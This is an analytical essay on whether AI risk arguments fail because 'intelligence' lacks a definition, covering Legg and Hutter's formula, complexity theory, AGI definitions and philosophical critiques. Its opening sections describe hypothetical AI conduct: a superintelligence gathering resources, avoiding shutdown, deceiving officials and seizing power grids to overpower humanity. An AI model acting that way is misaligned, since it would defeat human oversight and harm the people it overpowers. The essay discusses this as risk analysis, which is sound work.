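# The objection that intelligence cannot be defined, so AI risk is incoherent

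## What does the objection say, and who makes it?

The definitional objection is an argument against warnings that artificial intelligence (AI) could become dangerous by becoming more intelligent than people. Those who make it say that nobody can define intelligence, so a claim about machines having more of it than people has no clear meaning and cannot be judged likely or unlikely.

### The argument under attack

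The warning usually starts from the claim that people control what happens on Earth because they can plan, invent, persuade and work together, not because they are strong. AI systems may come to exceed people in these abilities. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book gave the debate much of its vocabulary, uses the word superintelligence for an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The goals of such a system may differ from ours because, according to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. Money, computing power and continued operation usually help in reaching a final goal, whatever it is, so the system would have a reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown.

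In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers, Eden (2016) found that nearly all careful versions of the argument for AI risk reject the robot uprising of films and locate the danger in indifference rather than malice, like the indifference people show towards an anthill when they build a motorway. Bostrom's 2003 example is a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips, and which turns first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. Eden also points out that the best-known argument that AI systems would try to preserve themselves, made by Steve Omohundro in 2008, covers only a restricted class of systems, such as self-improving ones that pursue a fixed measure of utility. Critics can therefore dispute much of the warning without questioning its vocabulary, but the definitional objection is to the vocabulary itself.

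### Three premises

Set out as an argument, the objection has three premises:

1. Intelligence has no agreed definition.
2. Nobody can assess a claim that uses an undefined term.
3. The risk argument needs the term.

If all three premises are true, and if "no agreed definition" means "undefined", then nobody can assess the risk argument. The next three sections test one premise each.

Few writers hold all three, and some accept the first without drawing the conclusion. Bruiger (2021), in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, argues that concepts of intelligence lack coherence. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine with the breadth of human ability.) People use the word both for behaviour they observe and for an inner capacity that supposedly produces it. Citing that capacity explains little, like saying that a sleeping potion works because it has the power to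 bring sleep. Yet Bruiger also warns that a truly autonomous machine would have a will of its own and that people might lose control of it. Eden comes close to the second premise, writing that the difficulty of defining AI undermines "our ability to assess its risks", but concludes that the subject needs more research because the range of possible outcomes is so wide.

The computer scientist Michael Littman makes a more practical complaint, that proposing specific safety mechanisms for AGI before anyone understands AGI is like trying to engineer airbags before anyone has thought of cars. He is objecting to the timing of the research, not to raising awareness in general terms. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a survey hostile to such views, quotes him at length. It also discusses the view that intelligence is a collection of task-specific tricks with no "crisp formalization",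 and answers that a machine that had mastered all of them would still be dangerous. The answer is brief, but it identifies the objection's weak point, the third premise. Kevin Kelly and Maciej Cegłowski make related complaints, Kelly that intelligence is not a "single dimension" and Cegłowski about "wooly definitions".

### Adams on intelligence and hardness

The fullest recent statement of the objection is Keith Adams's 2025 essay *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is.*, published by the investment firm Pebblebed. Adams is an engineer who first encountered what he calls "AI eschatology" in 2013, while starting the AI research laboratory FAIR. According to Adams, no concept in mathematics, information theory or computer science corresponds to intelligence in a way that would let anyone prove theorems about it, compute bounds on it or test a system for it. This claim is too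 strong as it stands, because Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published a mathematical measure of intelligence in 2007. Adams argues that abbreviations such as AGI sound technical but merely hide the lack of a technical concept. Attempts to supply one fail, he says, because people stop calling a mental process intelligent once they know how to systematise it, as happened with compilers and heuristic search, which both once counted as AI.

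Adams therefore calls an estimate of the probability of doom a "type error", the programmer's term for an operation on the wrong kind of thing, such as taking the square root of a word. On this view, the question of how likely catastrophe is has no numerical answer, so an estimate of ten per cent is neither too high nor too low. Adams is also targeting proposals to nationalise the industry, ban whole branches of research or fund an open-ended search for safety that has no test for success. For such policies he makes the second premise stricter, demanding a formal theory at least as strict as computational complexity.

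The objection alone gives no reason for calm, because if a claim is meaningless, so is its denial. Adams instead bases his reassurance on complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how many steps and how much memory a problem requires. In this field, an algorithm is efficient if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions a computer can check efficiently. Adams's examples are finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities, deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula, and choosing the most valuable goods that fit in a bag of limited capacity.

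Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for any of these problems. Whether one exists is the P versus NP question, which Adams concedes is open, though he says all serious researchers expect the answer to be no (P≠NP). He argues that hard problems therefore confine every computing system, however clever, and that engineers could add more on purpose, as cryptographers do when they design a cipher that an attacker can break only by solving one.

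### How much hardness rules out

If P≠NP, every efficient algorithm for an NP-hard problem fails on some inputs, and such inputs exist at arbitrarily large sizes. This limit concerns worst cases as problems grow. It does not imply that typical inputs are hard, that inputs of the size people actually meet are hard, or that good approximations are out of reach. A haulage firm, for example, needs only a shorter route than it has now, not the shortest possible one, and ordinary software can find it.

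A more serious difficulty is that hardness, as Adams stresses, is a property of problems, whereas the risk argument compares solvers. He acknowledges that the limits hold for people too, so they cannot show which of two parties is more capable. Perfect play in chess provably takes exponential time as the board grows, but the IBM computer Deep Blue still beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, because it only had to play better than he did. Adams is right to complain about thought experiments that simply grant a machine godlike computing power. But the steps that worry people, such as deceiving an official or seizing a power grid, do not require such power, and human hackers cut the electricity to part of Ukraine in 2015.

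Cryptography is his best case, but it relies on an assumption that is less certain than P≠NP. The encryption scheme RSA depends on the difficulty of factoring, which here means recovering two large primes from their product. Cryptographers assume that factoring is hard but have not proved it, and since most theorists doubt that factoring is NP-hard, even a proof of P≠NP would leave the question open.

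The public record also rose in September 2026, after standing at 829 bits since 2020. Eric Lu factored an 862-bit challenge number on 3 September (Cook, *New RSA number factored*). Sixteen days later Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, reached 896 bits (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). Weis used Anthropic's model Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics chips, and the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to Eisele (2026, *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*).

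None of this threatens the 2048-bit keys in common use. According to the monitoring site *Is RSA broken?*, factoring a 2048-bit number with the best public method for ordinary computers would be roughly 35 billion times harder than the new record, and the September results are engineering speedups. Adams's confidence about factoring has therefore held up.

Elsewhere it has held up less well. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a standard assumption, stronger than P≠NP, about the formula problem in Adams's list. In its usual form, for formulas with three terms per clause, it held that the worst case takes at least 2^(δ*n*) steps, where *n* is the number of variables and δ is some fixed number above zero. In October 2026, Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* refuted it with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*. A Claude model found the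 algorithm, and the proof exists in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. OpenAI announced a refutation by its own model at about the same time.

A month later, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported a second upset in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026): an AI had found a quantum algorithm that undercuts structured lattice problems. Several new encryption standards, meant to withstand quantum computers, rely on these problems. Aaronson saw no imminent danger, because the attack needs a quantum computer that nobody has and would be impractically slow even on one. The attack apparently doesn't affect less structured lattice problems, which need larger keys.

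Adams could also cite much of this. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated the input size at which OpenAI's algorithm stops being a plain exhaustive search. Even the faster version needs at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. In November both companies also proved VP≠VNP, a conjecture about hardness that is an algebraic analogue of P≠NP. The two results barely changed Aaronson's confidence in P≠NP, which *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) puts at 97 per cent before the October refutation, 95 after it and 96 after the November proof. But Szeider's calculation counts against hopes of a limit as well as hopes of a breakthrough. If an algorithm can overturn a famous hypothesis and make no difference on any input that fits in a computer, then theorems about how computation grows with input size are a poor guide to what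 a machine can do at the sizes that matter.

### Definitions with values in them

Adams treats the missing definition as a technical gap. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) give a better explanation. They call intelligence a thick concept, the philosophers' term for a concept that both describes and evaluates, as "healthy" does. To call behaviour intelligent is partly to approve of it, so people with different values will define the word differently, and more research alone will not make them agree.

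The definitions of AGI that they compare support this. OpenAI's charter describes systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work", which puts paid work above other kinds. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar propose a test in which a machine turns $100,000 into $1,000,000 within several months. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's test requires a machine to go into an average American home and make coffee, while a group led by Morris excludes physical tasks. Some definitions require human-like processes, and others consider only results. Because of these differences, a system could meet one definition but not another.

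This strongly supports the first premise, at least if its key word is "agreed", but gives much less support to the second. We can check whether a machine has made the coffee or the million dollars, and the dispute is over which achievement counts as general intelligence. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want people to make the value-laden choices openly and with more public participation. They do not regard the need for such choices as a flaw.

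### The claim that machines only simulate intelligence

The definitional objection is easily confused with another one, that machines have no real intelligence. In a 2026 comment in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that AI already has human-level intelligence, which they defined as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. In a February reply, *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Edward Feser (2026) argued that their definition is circular, because "cognitive" already means "requiring intelligence", and too broad, because a mere imitation would satisfy it.

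Feser then defines intelligence as the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another. He argues that computers respond only to the physical form of symbols, never to their meaning, so they simulate intelligence in the way a stage magician simulates magic. His argument therefore cannot support the first premise, because he thinks that intelligence has a good definition and that machines fail to meet it.

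Even if Feser's conclusion is right, it does not remove the danger. A chess program really wins the game, unlike a stage magician, who only appears to saw someone in half, and a proof that passes a mechanical check is a proof whether or not its author understood it. The risk argument concerns what machines may be able to do. To answer it, Feser would have to name something that a simulation could never do and that matters for gaining or keeping control, which his reply to the *Nature* piece does not do.

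## Is it true that intelligence has no definition?

Intelligence has many definitions. Legg and Hutter's *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) lists 71: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopaedias and expert groups, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. To their knowledge, it was the largest such collection. One dictionary defines intelligence as "the capacity to acquire and apply knowledge". The psychologist Herbert Woodrow called it "the capacity to acquire capacity", and Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, called it "the ability to solve hard problems". Edwin Boring, another psychologist, wrote in 1923 that intelligence is whatever intelligence tests measure.

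Legg and Hutter concede that intelligence has no standard definition, but they think many of the definitions they list mean the same thing in different words. They find three recurring features. Intelligence is a property of an individual agent interacting with an environment, it has to do with the agent's success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They combine these features into their own definition, that intelligence measures an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ...". Their definition leaves out learning and understanding because they treat these as means to achieving goals.

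### How far the definitions agree

The list is weaker evidence of agreement than its length suggests. Legg and Hutter picked out the common features themselves and did not have the entries sorted by an independent reader who didn't know what they hoped to find. They also already had their answer. The same sentence, which is one of the 71 entries, had appeared with a formula fourteen months earlier in their paper *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006), based on six quoted definitions.

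The word "goal" occurs in nine of the 18 definitions by AI researchers, two of the 35 by psychologists and none of the 18 from dictionaries and groups. This count understates the overlap, because definitions that mention adapting to a situation or solving a problem also imply some goal. Still, the emphasis on goals that is central to Legg and Hutter's definition is found mainly among AI researchers like themselves.

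Some entries also conflict with this because they define intelligence relative to a culture. Anne Anastasi calls intelligence "a composite of several functions" needed to get on in a particular culture, and Howard Gardner ties it to problems and products that some culture values. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), their full account of the formula, Legg and Hutter answer Anastasi by saying that culture is part of the agent's environment. This answer works less well against Gardner, because in his definition culture also determines which achievements count.

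The AI researchers also disagree among themselves. Ray Kurzweil and Pei Wang both include limited resources in their definitions, while Legg and Hutter leave them out because a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. Woodrow's definition raises the question of whether a child, who learns fast but knows little, is as intelligent as an adult, which Legg and Hutter call a fundamental point of divergence.

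Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about AI risk, was more critical of the catalogue. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) he dismisses the dictionary and psychologist entries as "mere black boxes containing human parts". In other words, a definition that mentions reasoning or judgement doesn't explain what those are or how to recognise them in something unlike a person. He compares giving machines an IQ test to designing the Wright brothers' aircraft around a "Fly-Q" test standardised on the average pigeon. He quotes three of the AI researchers' entries with approval, including Legg and Hutter's, as close to his own notion of optimization. But he is too hard on the psychologists, since J. P. Das's entry, the ability to plan and structure behaviour "with an end in view", would apply to a machine as well as to a person.

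### From a sentence to a formula

Legg and Hutter went further than anyone else in the catalogue by stating their definition mathematically. They treat every task as an exchange between an agent, π, and an environment, μ. In each round, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent replies with an action. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and earns a dollar if it is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head. If they are biased, a capable agent will eventually notice and change its guess. The agent can learn the task from the rewards without anyone explaining it.

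The agent's success in an environment, V(π, μ), is its expected total reward there. Legg and Hutter consider only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so V lies between 0 and 1.

Legg and Hutter's "wide range of environments" is every environment whose behaviour, including any chance element, a computer program could describe. There are infinitely many, so Legg and Hutter cannot weight them all equally. They give simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests rely on the same principle. When asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, almost everyone says 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

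To measure simplicity they use Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K, because a short loop can print it, while a long random string has a high K, because no program much shorter than the string itself will do. An environment with complexity K(μ) gets the weight 2^(−K(μ)), so each extra bit halves it. The universal intelligence of an agent is then its expected reward in each environment, multiplied by that environment's weight and added up over all of them:

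Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

No program can compute K for every object, so nobody can calculate Υ exactly. Legg and Hutter accept this because they wanted to define intelligence first and leave testing for later. They compare their definition to the mathematical definition of a random sequence, which is exact even though no finite set of tests can establish that a sequence is random.

### Which agents score high

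Deep Blue does badly on this measure. It would get a lot of reward in chess, but chess has a small weight because it takes a fairly long program to describe, and Deep Blue is useless in every other environment. Legg and Hutter compare it with a very simple learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations, picks the best one 90 per cent of the time and otherwise acts at random. This learner would lose to Deep Blue at chess, but its Υ is higher because it gets some reward in almost every environment. The ranking is sensible if the aim is to measure generality, but it also means that a low score doesn't guarantee that a system is harmless, since a narrow system can be very capable in the one environment that matters.

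AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined several years earlier, ranks highest. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, weights each by 2^(−K), and chooses the action with the highest expected reward across all of them. No computer could run it. Its rank isn't independent evidence that the measure is right, because Legg and Hutter derived Υ from an ordering of agents that Hutter had built around AIXI's equations. AIXI also isn't the best agent for every purpose. Hibbard (2014) remarks in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that nobody would want to be a passenger in a car that AIXI was driving, because it starts with no knowledge of our world.

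Υ depends only on what an agent does, which exposes it to two objections from philosophy. Ned Block imagined a machine that passes for intelligent by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but produces fluent Chinese answers by following rules. Legg and Hutter reply to Block that an agent with a high Υ can solve a huge range of problems, and that they "simply do not care" whether it uses a clever algorithm or a huge table. They reply to Searle that if understanding makes no measurable difference to performance, it has no practical importance, and if it does, Υ already partly measures it. These replies may dismiss the objections too quickly as an account of the everyday word "intelligence", but they are right for the risk argument, for the same reason that Feser's distinction between real and simulated intelligence did not remove the danger.

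Legg and Hutter report that the most common criticism they heard was that an equation for intelligence is obviously wrong, but none of the critics could tell them why. Their equation does have a concrete flaw, which lies in the term K.

### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the computer or programming language it is written for, so Legg and Hutter have to fix a reference machine, the universal computer on which they count program lengths. This choice can change how much weight each environment gets. Suppose that on one machine a coin game has complexity K = 3 and a maze has K = 10, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/1024. A second machine that swaps the two complexities also swaps the weights.

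| Agent | Reward in coin game | Reward in maze | Score on first machine | Score on second machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.063 | 0.1255 |

A is about twice as intelligent as B on the first machine, but B is more than a hundred times as intelligent as A on the second, even though neither agent has changed. The example leaves out all the other environments, which are included in the real sum and could reduce or undo the reversal.

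A standard theorem limits how much K depends on the choice of universal machine. Any universal machine can imitate any other by running a translating program, so changing the machine raises K by at most the length of that program. This increase is negligible for very complex objects, but adding a constant to K multiplies the weight by a constant factor. A difference of seven bits changes each weight by a factor of 2^7, or 128. Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2006 that this could change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple.

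Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proved that for any environment there is a reference machine on which every agent's score equals half its reward in that environment, plus an arbitrarily small remainder. The "universal" intelligence score on such a machine therefore measures almost only skill at a single task. The machine runs the chosen environment when it receives the one-bit program "1", and it requires a long run of zeros in front of nearly every other program, so all other environments together have almost no weight in the score.

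Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, later showed that an AIXI built on one reference machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when the measure is based on another. Even if AIXI is held fixed, there is a measure on which it scores almost 0 while the best agent scores almost 1. And for any policy a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, there is a reference machine that gives it almost the maximum score.

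Their proof uses what they call a dogmatic prior, which gives high probability to a world that behaves normally while the agent follows a prescribed policy but never gives any reward again once the agent deviates. An AIXI with this prior follows the policy to avoid the penalty, unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. Since it never deviates, it never learns that the penalty isn't real. A system that only predicts doesn't have this problem, because it sees what happens next whatever it guessed, while an agent sees only the consequences of the actions it takes. For the predictor, a bad choice of machine therefore causes only a limited number of mistakes.

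Leike and Hutter also prove that no agent does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in at least one. Combined with Hibbard's result, this means that whenever two agents would earn different rewards in some environment, one reference machine ranks the first above the second and another reverses the order. Υ is therefore a family of measures, one for each machine, and "more intelligent" has no definite meaning until someone chooses a machine.

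These are worst-case results. Hibbard, and Leike and Hutter, designed their machines to produce them, and Leike and Hutter call theirs unnatural. But nobody has managed to say what makes a machine natural. Markus Müller tried to derive a preferred machine from how easily universal machines simulate one another, and found that the calculation has no solution. Requiring a short translator to some trusted machine still leaves open which machine to trust.

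Weighting all environments equally would not help either. Hibbard also considered a finite version of the measure, in which environments have a limited number of states, never return to the same state, and count equally if they are the same size. Every agent then gets exactly the same score, because past events give no information about future ones. A useful measure has to favour some environments over others, and Hibbard concludes that the weights should reflect the world we live in. This is reasonable for the risk argument, which is about what machines could do on Earth and doesn't need an average over all computable worlds, but it means giving up on a measure free of any human standpoint.

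The formula therefore only partly answers Adams's claim that mathematics has no such concept. People can prove theorems about universal intelligence, but several of the most important ones are unfavourable to it. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) also objects that environments with a Kolmogorov complexity K of at most 100 determine almost all of the score, although almost all environments are more complex than that.

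### A version that runs

Experiments can partly show how much the choice of machine matters in practice. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) replaced the infinite sum with a random sample of environments and called the result the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. Their reference machine was an extended version of BF, a tiny programming language with eight symbols. They generated programs at random, which makes short ones more likely without computing K. They discarded programs that ran too long and let each agent interact with the rest for rewards between −100 and +100. One bit of each program determines whether its rewards are reversed, so an agent acting at random scores zero on average.

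Legg and Veness tested six agents, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs. With 100,000 rounds per environment, the order from worst to best was:

1. Random, which scored zero as expected.
2. Freq, which tracks the average reward of each action and ignores what it observes.
3. Q(0), a standard learning algorithm that links actions to observations.
4. Q(λ), a more general form of the same algorithm.
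5. HLQ(λ), which also adjusts its own learning rate.
6. MC-AIXI, a computable approximation to AIXI.

Legg and Veness expected this order. With fewer rounds, MC-AIXI fell in the ranking, apparently because its complex model of the world takes longer to learn, but the order of the others didn't change. Small changes to the machine, such as more symbols on its tape or a different order of outputs, had little effect on the results.

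That is mildly reassuring, but Legg and Veness describe it as a single data point and call the measure's dependence on the reference machine perhaps its most worrying potential problem. A replication, *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (2018), matched the original results well for Freq and the three Q-type learners but got different values for MC-AIXI, the top-ranked agent.

None of these tests included people, so we can't tell from them how far any machine is from human level. Legg and Hutter had already wondered in 2007 whether humans would score very high, since the brain is so specialised for the human senses. Legg and Veness mention a related test by other researchers, on small environments with random transitions, in which people did no better than a simple Q-learning program. A test that can produce this result may measure something well, but it is a poor guide to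 who would win a contest for control of a power grid.

### Scoring machines on human abilities

A more recent paper, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025), defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from decades of test results. The theory puts a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow skills below those. The paper tests ten abilities, each worth up to 10 per cent of the total score, and a total of 100 per cent means AGI.

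GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 per cent and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57. GPT-5's results varied widely by ability, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. In people, scores on different mental tests tend to rise and fall together, which is why psychologists speak of a general factor. A machine need not follow that pattern, so Kevin Kelly's complaint that intelligence is not a single dimension is stronger for machines than for people. These scores are well out of date, since newer models have long overtaken GPT-5, but researchers still rely on them. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) takes its figures from the 2025 table.

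The approach avoids the reference machine but requires other choices. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits it with a century of test construction and a precise comparison group, but notes that the theory's origin in psychology does not justify later decisions about how to adapt the tests to machines and weight them. Weighting the ten abilities equally, for example, is a convention. The definition also leaves open whether performing well when prompted is enough, though a system that only answers questions poses different risks from one that acts by itself.

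In 2007, Legg and Hutter objected to an earlier proposal of this kind. They argued that when a person does well on an IQ test, we can assume the same ability will show up elsewhere, but a machine might be just a collection of programs for answering typical test questions and nearly useless at anything else.

The first premise is true if it means that researchers have not settled on one definition of intelligence, for reasons deeper than a lack of effort. But the objection also depends on intelligence being undefined, which does not follow from disagreement over the definition. Once someone has fixed a reference machine or a set of tests, a claim that one system scores higher than another is true or false.

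## Must a word be defined before an argument can use it?

Most people who warn about superintelligence have not specified a reference machine or a set of tests, so according to the second premise, nobody can assess their warnings. But a poorly defined word can spoil an argument by having no definition at all, by covering many quantities when the argument needs one, or by changing its meaning between steps.

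### Recognising examples without a definition

In a 1966 article on Plato's *Euthyphro*, the philosopher Peter Geach described what he called the Socratic fallacy, which consists of two assumptions he found in Plato's Socrates. The first is that you cannot know a word applies to something unless you can give a general criterion for applying it. The second is that examples are no use in working out what the word means. Anyone who accepts both cannot begin to define a word, because they need the definition to recognise examples and cannot use examples to find the definition. Geach answered that "We know heaps of things without being able to define the terms" (quoted in Wolfsdorf 2004, *The Socratic Fallacy and the Epistemological Priority of Definitional Knowledge*).

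In one of Geach's examples, someone says that machines are not even alive, let alone able to think, and another person challenges him to define "alive". Geach considered this a clear case of the fallacy. The person challenged is a sceptic about thinking machines, so anyone who demands a definition from people who warn about AI should also demand one from people who are sure that machines cannot think.

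Borges (2018), in *Definição em Sócrates e a crítica de Geach*, objects that Geach never shows the demand for a definition to be a mistake in every context. Geach's other example is a philosopher who will not accept that a proper name is a word until someone has rigorously defined "word". Borges thinks the request may be reasonable in that technical dispute. *Plato and the "Socratic Fallacy"* adds that Plato expected an explanation wherever someone claims to know something, so the demand makes sense on his conception of knowledge. This may justify Socrates' demand, but it does little to support the second premise, which is about whether we can assess a claim at all, since we assess weather forecasts without calling them knowledge in Plato's sense.

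Geach did require that people in a discussion agree on either some clear examples or a criterion, since otherwise they cannot tell whether they mean the same thing. People agree on many examples of intelligence. Nearly everyone accepts that designing a submarine takes intelligence and that people have more of it than mice. They disagree about present-day AI, as Feser's quarrel with the *Nature* article shows.

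Some scholars think Socrates wanted definitions only for borderline or disputed cases, such as whether Euthyphro's father did something unholy by causing a man's death in peculiar circumstances. Wolfsdorf rejects this reading of Plato, but asking for definitions only in such cases is a sensible rule for arguments about AI. A machine better than people at every mental task would clearly be more intelligent. If it were better at some tasks and worse at others, we would need either a definition or a different word.

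### Work that came before the definition

Luke Muehlhauser, then director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies AI risk, discussed the demand for definitions in MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013). He had heard this demand from experts. When someone asked Pat Hayes, a former president of a leading association of AI researchers, when human-level AI would arrive, Hayes replied that he did not consider the notion meaningful.

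Muehlhauser answers that exact definitions usually come late. He quotes the physicist Milan Ćirković, who points out that nobody properly defined "number" in the modern sense until after mathematicians developed axiomatic set theory in the twentieth century. Mathematicians also used the square root of −1 for about two hundred years before they could say what it meant, because it shortened their work and gave correct results.

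These cases are awkward for Adams, who wants a technical concept that people can prove theorems about. More than two thousand years before anyone had the modern definition of a number, Euclid proved that there is no largest prime. The comparison is limited, however, because mathematicians agreed on how to calculate with numbers and could check one another's results, while people who argue about superintelligence have nothing as good.

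Muehlhauser's main example is the term "self-driving car", which has had various vague definitions since the 1930s. It is unclear whether the term covers a car that follows a buried cable, or a modified 1955 Studebaker that braked for obstacles by itself but could only make turns programmed in advance. In 1995 a car called Navlab crossed the United States and drove itself for 98.2 per cent of the trip. Google's cars had covered more than 500,000 miles by 2013 but still struggled with snow. Engineers made this progress without settling which vehicles counted as self-driving, and Muehlhauser is glad that nobody waited for a definition before discussing the subject seriously.

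He adds in a note that the engineers did have exact measures of other things, such as accident rates and how often a car could drive unassisted. AI researchers have many exact measures too, but he admits it is hard to tell how much progress on any of them contributes to general intelligence. So the example shows that a loose term is harmless when people can measure what they care about, which AI researchers are less able to do than the car engineers were.

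Muehlhauser also concedes that a term is useless if it carries no information. A simple test is whether the word rules anything out. "More intelligent than people" passes, since it would be false of a machine that people could outwit at every task. It is much less clear what else the phrase rules out, and a forecast that superintelligence will arrive by a certain year can't be more exact than the word "superintelligence" is.

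### Many abilities and no common scale

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on his blog The Technium in 2017, Kevin Kelly argues that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. He says nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where several thousand acorns are, which no person could do, but it is dim in other ways. Legg and Hutter's formula would rank the animals, but the ranking could depend on which reference machine is used.

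*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, accepts that intelligence may have many dimensions but denies that this makes comparisons of intelligence meaningless. Playing center field in baseball, for example, takes running, throwing and several kinds of batting skill. Every major-league center fielder is still vastly better at it than the blogger, because the player is better at each skill.

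The following scores are invented, and each column has its own unit:

| | Months ahead it can plan | People it persuades, out of 100 | Software flaws it finds in a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Machine A | 12 | 45 | 40 |
| Machine B | 1 | 15 | 900 |

Machine A beats the person in every column. We can say so without deciding how many software flaws are worth one persuaded official, and it would still be true if we measured planning in days. Any formula that combines the three scores and rises whenever one of them rises will rank A above the person. Some of these formulas rank Machine B above the person and others rank it below, and the table gives no reason to prefer one formula to another.

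The mathematician Olle Häggström uses the word this way in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), where making an agent more intelligent means improving it on at least one dimension without making it worse on any other. A reader of the Princeton blog objected that we know which skills make up center field but don't know which ones make up intelligence. This is a fair point, because a fourth column might show the person ahead of Machine A. But the risk argument depends only on the abilities that matter for gaining or keeping control, and people can name many of those.

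Kelly himself treats the comparison as meaningful. He predicts that AI systems will exceed us in many dimensions but that "no one entity will do all we do better". In other words, he predicts that superintelligence, in roughly Bostrom's sense, will never exist, which can be true only if the word means something. His evidence is that two centuries after the industrial revolution, no single machine can beat an average person at every physical task. Engineers have to accept trade-offs, and he expects the same of minds. This is a proper argument, but it is weaker for software than for machinery, because one computer can run many specialised programs and several AI systems could work together.

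Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, defend a more careful version of Kelly's view in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026). They argue that any single score for general intelligence would be arbitrary, because another, similarly plausible model would always give a very different result. They expect AI to be superhuman at some tasks and worse than people at others, and to make mistakes that few people would make, such as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle. They say one such mistake doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions don't show that people lack it. They still define general intelligence, much as Legg and Hutter do, but treat it as a matter of degree along a great many dimensions.

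They also think a mixed profile is much more likely than a system that outperforms people at virtually everything. If they are right, "superintelligence" is a poor name for the danger, but the danger may remain. Machine B plans badly, but it could do enormous harm if it can break into almost any computer and someone else plans for it. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, notes that an AI that is not a superintelligence might still be able to overpower humanity if it were superior in a few strategically important areas.

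The lack of a common scale is a bigger problem for claims about how fast intelligence will grow. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design an even better one, leading to an "intelligence explosion". People often describe this as exponential growth, but a table like the one above shows only that A is ahead, not by how much overall, so "twice as intelligent" has no meaning. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that if intelligences have no linear order, whatever is growing exponentially cannot be intelligence.

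In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers offered a way to make the argument without defining intelligence. He replaces intelligence with any capacity that amplifies itself, meaning that a system with more of it can build systems with more still. Skill at designing AI is the obvious candidate, and other capacities matter only if they increase along with it. This avoids the need for a single scale, but it shows that the argument assumes these capacities do increase together. A system that gets better at designing AI may or may not get better at persuading officials, and we can't learn which from a definition.

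### Vague words and ambiguous words

The programmer Maciej Cegłowski objects that the meaning of "intelligence" keeps changing. In his talk *Superintelligence* (2016), published on his site Idle Words, he calls general intelligence a "famously slippery" concept. Depending on the context, it can mean human-like reasoning, skill at designing AI, the ability to understand and model human behaviour, proficiency with language, or success at predicting the future. He adds that without a definition we don't know whether intelligence is a quantity that can be maximised. For all we know, he says, human-level intelligence is a trade-off, and anything much smarter would spend its time in despair or contemplation.

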